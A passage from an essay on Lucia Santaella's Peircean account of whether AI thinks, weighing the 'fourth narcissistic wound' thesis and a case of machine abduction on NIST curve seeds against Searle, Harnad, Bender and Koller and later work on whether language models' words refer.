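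Generative AI moves language itself outside humans. In the interview with Ormaneze, Santaella says that it displays a "fully semiotic and intersemiotic" nature, which people used to regard as exclusively human. She means that it works with words, images, sounds and mixtures of them. This is hard to dispute as a description of its output. But in the same answer she calls the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4o an astonishing imitation of the human, and an imitation could be fully semiotic only on the surface.

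Calling AI an extension of our intelligence is in tension with saying that it thinks. An abacus extends its user's mind but has no thoughts. If a language model is like an abacus, the user does the thinking. A model that thinks is more like a colleague, and people don't usually call their colleagues extensions of themselves. Santaella can use Peirce's inkstand example to say that thought can be spread across a person and a tool. That fits Allen's 900 versions well, but it fits less well when a system works for hours while its user is asleep.

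In her 2024 essay, Santaella writes that all the responsibility is human "for now", but she doesn't explain what could change that. She also writes that investors and developers owe society an ethical account of what AI does, and that the public should demand it.

### The fourth narcissistic wound

Santaella and Dora Kaufman, a colleague at PUC-SP, draw on a 1917 article by Sigmund Freud to explain why people are hostile to AI even if it extends us. Freud held that science had dealt three blows to humanity's self-love. Copernicus removed the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin placed humans among the animals, and psychoanalysis showed that the conscious self is not master of its own mind. Santaella and Kaufman propose ChatGPT as the fourth blow, because it entered "our linguistic capacity", which people had thought was theirs alone. This would also explain why image generators had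 drawn less reaction a few months earlier, since they threatened people who make pictures for a living, whereas everyone uses language.

They take a second idea from the historian Bruce Mazlish, who in 1993 reinterpreted Freud's blows as the removal of false gaps, such as those between the Earth and the cosmos or between humans and other animals. Mazlish added a fourth gap, between humans and machines, and argued that it was also false because people and their tools developed together.

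This diagnosis is plausible as cultural history, but it fails as a reply to critics, because people can be wounded by a claim and still be right to reject it. Copernicus's system won acceptance through astronomy, and the offence it caused was not evidence for it. The diagnosis also does not fit every critic. Olezza denies that neural networks have semiosis but finds it in microbes and bees, so she can hardly be trying to reserve it for humans. One could also reverse the diagnosis and say that people are flattered to believe they have built a mind.

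Mazlish's idea is a stronger argument, because it is about humans and machines rather than anyone's motives. But things can develop together without sharing abilities, as hands and hammers did without hammers becoming dexterous. To be consistent, critics who accept that plants are intelligent but deny that machines are should still say what the difference is, and some of them do.

The article is also hard to reconcile with Santaella's essay from later in 2024, which argues that AI in any form reasons. In the article, Santaella and Kaufman describe the applications of generative AI as "nothing more than simulations" and report, without objecting, a Montreal panel's verdict that ChatGPT lacked reasoning. OpenAI released o1 between the two publications, but the essay's argument relies on neural networks in general, which already included ChatGPT.

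### Abduction, "for now"

Even in that later essay, Santaella writes that AI is not yet capable of abduction, and that forming explanatory hypotheses remains a human privilege "for now". Her reason is that abduction is a hybrid of instinct and reason. This is in tension with the "for now", because if the instinct has to be that of a living thing, no improvement in AI will supply it. If a machine could acquire something equivalent, we need to look at what machines do to tell whether any has.

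A result from October 2026 is a good test. Much of the web's security relies on a few elliptic curves, mathematical objects that the US standards agency NIST published in 2000. According to the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, their designers put arbitrary numbers called seeds through a scrambling function and derived some of each curve's parameters from the output. The procedure was meant to show that nobody had picked the curves for a secret weakness. But the National Security Agency supplied the seeds without an explanation, and some people suspected a backdoor. Jerry Solinas, the mathematician said to have generated the seeds, died in 2023. The seeds were rumoured to be scrambled English sentences, and Schneier's *Bounty to Recover NIST’s Elliptic Curve Seeds* reported a $12,000 prize for recovering the originals.

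In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that one of its Claude models had worked out where the seeds came from in under half an hour. They came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock, not from a sentence. Valsorda, who had announced the bounty, reproduced the result and described it that month in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*.

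Peirce's three kinds of inference fit the case. The unexplained seeds are the surprising fact, and abduction supplies the hypothesis that they came from a generator started from the clock. Such a generator always gives the same numbers from the same starting point, so we can deduce that if the hypothesis is true, some clock time must yield exactly these seeds. Checking this prediction against the published seeds is induction, and so is Valsorda's reproduction, which confirms the answer but can't show where the idea of a clock came from.

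Claude may have noticed something about the seeds, or it may have recalled that programmers often start generators this way and tried the usual ones. Peirce's definition of abduction covers the second route too, though it sounds less inspired. A doctor who explains a fever by a throat infection also chooses from known causes, and that is a standard case of abduction. Claude could not have tried every possible origin of a number, so something had to narrow the options before it started checking. If a person at Anthropic suggested the clock, that person made the abduction, but if Claude came up with the idea, a machine has done what Santaella reserved for humans.

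In November 2026, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The result has no bearing on this question, because Peirce counts mathematical proof as deduction.

If Claude did make the guess, Santaella could reply that it did so without instinct. But Peirce appealed to instinct to explain why people guess right far more often than chance would allow, and training gives a model a comparable advantage by making some explanations come up long before others. She could argue more persuasively that the surprise came from people, who had found the seeds suspicious, asked about them for years and put up money for an answer before Claude began. A junior doctor's guess about the cause of a fever is still an abduction, though, even if a nurse noticed the fever first.

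## How does this answer differ from the English-language debate about symbol grounding?

Santaella starts by asking whether machines think. English-language philosophy of AI has often started from the worry that a machine could use words flawlessly without any of them being about anything. This is the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols inside a system come to be about things in the world and not only about other symbols. "Symbol" here means a mark that a program handles by its shape alone, whether or not the mark stands for anything, which differs from Peirce's sense of the word.

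### A room, a dictionary and an octopus

By 1980, programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale could answer questions about short stories. If a story said that a man was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out of the restaurant without paying, such a program could answer that he hadn't eaten it. Some researchers concluded that the program understood the story. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the American philosopher John Searle (1980) replied by imagining himself locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing, a language he didn't know, and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which Chinese characters to hand out in response to the ones he receives. The people outside call the papers a story, questions and answers, and they can't tell his answers from a native speaker's. Searle argued that he would still understand no Chinese, and that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand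 the story either, because it has nothing he lacks.

Several researchers suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answered that the camera would only send him more characters, and that some of the characters he handed out would move the robot's legs without his knowing it. He accepted that machines can think, since he counted the brain as one, but he denied that running a program is enough.

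Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagines learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it, as code-breakers do with ancient scripts, but someone with no first language would go endlessly from one meaningless string to another. Harnad adds in a footnote that the whole of Chinese literature would be no more help. This is close to an objection to language models, made decades before they existed.

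Harnad's solution is to base the meaning of symbols on the senses. A system first forms "iconic representations", which are copies of the patterns that objects such as horses make on its sensors. These let it tell one horse from another. It then uses neural networks to learn which features separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features. Once it has learned "stripes" in the same way, it can combine the names into "zebra = horse + stripes" and recognise a zebra the first time it sees one. On Harnad's account, if the system could identify and describe things as widely as people can, its symbols would have meaning of their own. He therefore gives the senses a role in producing meaning that Searle denies them.

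*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller 2020) applies the symbol grounding problem to language models. It defines meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke. In its thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies from their statistical patterns, then cuts the cable and impersonates B. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!" without being caught, because A supplies the meaning. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer, since it has never connected "stick" or "bear" with anything in the world.

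Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice in an emergency, so the question no longer distinguishes them from a person who understands it. Many also learn from images and people's ratings, while the argument covers only systems that learn from text alone. The argument's claim about meaning could still be right, because the man in the Chinese room also gives convincing answers without understanding Chinese.

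### Whether a model's words refer

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of the language-technology researchers polled in 2022 agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The survey also describes the argument that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. For example, nobody can see a prime number or touch justice, but text records how people connect these words to others.

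That reply is weaker for "fever", which people do feel and measure. A better reply is that speakers can refer to things they have never encountered. Most people who mention Napoleon never met him, but their use of the name goes back through books and teachers to people who did. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, reports that Mandelkern and Linzen extend this argument to language models, whose training texts have a history of being used to refer. Rhee also discusses Koch, who argues that models can inherit the reference of names through such chains of use.

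Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, agree that a model's words can refer without the model having a body or a camera. But they require more than a chain of use. As Rhee summarises their conditions, a model's internal states must carry information about the world, and its history must have given them the function of carrying it. They think training on human ratings can help meet these conditions. If raters reward true answers about fevers, for example, training favours internal states that track fevers, not just states that predict the next word. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not infer from this that the model understands anything.

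Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) base the opposing case on intentions in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They imagine that Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and would naturally take her to mean the cricket bat, yet most people would judge that she has said something false. Her intention therefore helps to fix what her word means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has no such intention, so nothing settles what its words mean, although readers can still learn truths from them.

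They also hold that "Malik is quite tall" has no determinate meaning when a model produces it, because nothing settles whether Malik is being compared with five-year-olds or with adults. But they make an exception for output that relies on a user's earlier prompt. This is a large exception, since chatbots nearly always answer prompts.

It doesn't refute the argument about Sita, which depends on whether anything in a model plays the role of an intention. Rhee points out that nobody can inspect another speaker's private link between a word and a thing. We judge that people are referring to Paris because they can distinguish it from Paris, Texas, accept corrections and keep to the subject. Language models do much of this too. Rhee concludes only that they may have a derivative form of reference, which comes from human practice through language. This is more convincing than calling their output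 meaningless, because it relies on the same evidence we use to judge one another and doesn't attribute human experience to models.

### One sentence from a chatbot

Suppose a nurse pastes a patient's notes, including a temperature of 39 °C, into a chatbot, and it writes "The patient has a fever." Harnad would ask how the word "fever" is connected to fevers inside the chatbot, without relying on the nurse for that connection. A Peircean asks what connects the sentence, the heat of this patient's body and the effect the sentence produces, such as the nurse's decision to give a drug. Those three things need not all be inside the chatbot.

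The difference shows when the same sentence appears in other settings:

| Setting | Whom "the patient" picks out | A possible interpretant |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse has pasted in the notes on bed 4 | The person in bed 4, through the notes | The nurse gives a drug |
| A teacher has asked for a sentence containing "fever" | Nobody | A pupil translates the sentence |
| A thermometer on bed 4 sends its readings to the model | The person in bed 4, through the thermometer | The model asks for a second measurement |

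The model could have the same weights in every case, so nobody could tell from the weights alone which patient the sentence is about. That depends on what the sentence is connected to and what effects it has.

Harnad could reply that this explains "the patient" but not "fever". He could add that a printed sentence also depends on its setting, and that the meanings in a book come from people's heads. But Peirce held that a writer's thoughts are more in the printed copies than in the brain. Harnad and Peirce disagree about whether a sign needs a meaning that belongs to the system producing it.

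The disagreement with Searle is narrower than it looks. He accepts that users find meaning in a computer's output, so he has no reason to object when the nurse supplies the interpretant. He would object to the last row, where the model is supposed to interpret the reading. The Peircean triad allows for this but does not prove that it happens.

Some participants in the grounding debate also look for meaning outside the machine. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that what words refer to depends in large part on the history of the community that uses them. Bender and Koller formally define meaning as a set of pairs, each with an expression and an intent, while Peirce requires a third term, the interpretant. But their account of communication also includes a listener who works out the intent, and the listener's conclusion is effectively an interpretant, though they don't call it that.

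### The ground humans stand on

Santaella comes closest to the grounding question at two points in her 2024 essay. OpenAI had announced that o1 could reason about safety rules in context, and she expects readers to wonder how a machine could have a context. She answers that this is hard to understand if we reduce context to the ground we humans stand on, but that context is also a system of internal references, like the one that makes the syntax of a language work. In "The patient has a fever. She needs rest", a reader can connect "she" to "the patient" from the text alone.

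This explains how a chatbot can keep track of a conversation. It doesn't answer Harnad, because his Chinese dictionary is also a system of internal references. Coelho Mollo and Millière call such links between words "relational grounding" and distinguish them from the connection between words and things.

Santaella ends the essay by writing that AI may think, reason and even act as an agent, but that in its "incorporeal being" it is outside the world we walk in. She adds, "And may it stay that way", under prudent human guardianship.

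This concedes little to Searle, because he objects to programs and would object just as firmly to a program with a body. He would object more to Santaella's belief that minds differ by degree. For him, the study of mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and a theory that contradicts this is false.

It concedes more to Harnad, who would say that a system outside the world can only define words by other words. But the same essay says that AI extracts its data from reality and must answer to reality, which nothing wholly outside the world could do. These statements are compatible only if "the world we walk in" means bodily life. On that reading, Santaella accepts that a chatbot has never shivered or touched a hot forehead, but not that its word "fever" is meaningless. Her final wish that AI stay out of our world still conflicts with Harnad's solution, which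 is to ground a machine by giving it senses.

She does not develop this reply herself. Neither Harnad nor Searle appears in the essay, its bibliography, or her interview with Ormaneze.

### How a model's signs get their indices

In Peirce's terms, the dictionary is full of symbols for people who read Chinese, but a newcomer has no index connecting any of them to a thing. The grounding problem then becomes the question of how a model's signs get their indices. This restates the problem, but the restatement is useful because parts of the new question have answers.

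The notes or the thermometer supply the index for "the patient". The word "fever" is connected to actual fevers through training. Rhee traces this connection from events in the world to what people do, then to language, training data, the model's parameters and its output. Doctors wrote "fever" partly because they saw patients with high temperatures. A model's use of the word is therefore an index of many past fevers together, much as a generated picture of a dog is an index of the pictures in the training data.

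Adding a camera would give the model more indices, though *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that the model's access to the world would still be mediated. A doctor who measures body heat with a thermometer also has mediated access to it, but we don't conclude that the word "fever" is meaningless when the doctor uses it.

A real connection with an object does not amount to meaning. Harnad says that his iconic representations have a "purely causal connection" with objects and no more mean them than the image in a camera does. Peirce's automatic heater also has a real connection with heat, but nothing in it takes the reading to be about the heat. For Coelho Mollo and Millière, meaning also requires a function, and for Nöth in 2008 it required a purpose. When a chatbot withdraws "fever" after learning about the hot tea, a Peircean can call the withdrawal an interpretant,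 while Searle would call it one more string of characters. Restating the problem in Peirce's terms does not settle that dispute, but it directs attention to whether the system treats its signs as things that can be wrong.

Kearney and Oxton (2019), in *Making Meaning*, consider the opposite case, a system with plenty of indices. A reinforcement learning program learns by acting and receiving signals from its environment. It might learn to predict how soon it will hit a wall if it keeps going. After each step, it compares its prediction with what happened and adjusts its weights. Kearney and Oxton argue that such a prediction still falls short of meaning in Peirce's sense. The prediction blends all the program's experience, so the program can't recognise the wall as the one it hit ten steps ago. It lacks a general idea to apply to the particular case. They suggest that it might gain one by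 combining many predictions into a model of its environment.

Connection alone is therefore no better than generality alone. *Navigational Thinking as an Emerging Paradigm of Computer Science* (2026) overlooks this when it presents the shift "from 'where' to 'whereto'" in generative AI as a move from symbols to indices. It quotes Peirce's requirement that an index be "really affected by that Object". A weathercock meets this requirement because the wind turns it, but having a direction would not be enough on its own.

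### A divide that is only partly one of language

In the interview with Ormaneze, Santaella says that Peirce will never be mainstream in the English-speaking world, because analytic philosophy neglects feeling, otherness, habit and ethics. Her criticism applies fairly well to Harnad's 1990 article but poorly to Rhee's account of reference, which includes feelings, social uses and practices of correction.

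Harnad doesn't cite Peirce, but his solution also resembles Peirce's theory of signs. The patterns that horses make on a retina resemble horses and are caused by them, so they can serve as both icons and indices, as photographs do. The names built on these patterns are symbols. Harnad and Peirce both think that words depend on other kinds of sign, although Harnad doesn't consider those signs meaningful by themselves.

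Some English-language work on machine learning openly draws on Peirce. *On Semiotic-Grounded Interpretive Evaluation of Generative Art* (2026) writes interpretation as *i* = *η*(*s*), where an interpreter *η* turns a sign *s* into an interpretant *i*, and *η* can be a person or a computational model. This assumes that a computational model can interpret signs, which Searle disputes. The formula also leaves out the object, which the paper has to add separately.

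Friedman and Thellefsen (2025), in *The Peircean Theory of AI*, treat a model's outputs as interpretants that require no conscious mind. But they distinguish "genuine semiosis" from a machine's simulation of it, and consider AI limited in using symbols to make arguments. Their account of how a model answers includes abduction as the step that produces a provisional response. Santaella, by contrast, grants AI deduction and induction but not yet abduction.

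Other semioticians who write in English deny that machines interpret at all. Walsh Matthews and Danesi (2019), in *AI*, hold that meaning comes from the interaction of body, mind and environment, and that a computer processes information, whereas a human mind interprets it. On this point they are closer to Barbosa, who writes in Portuguese, than to Friedman and Thellefsen. Semioticians writing in both languages disagree about whether an interpretant needs a living body.
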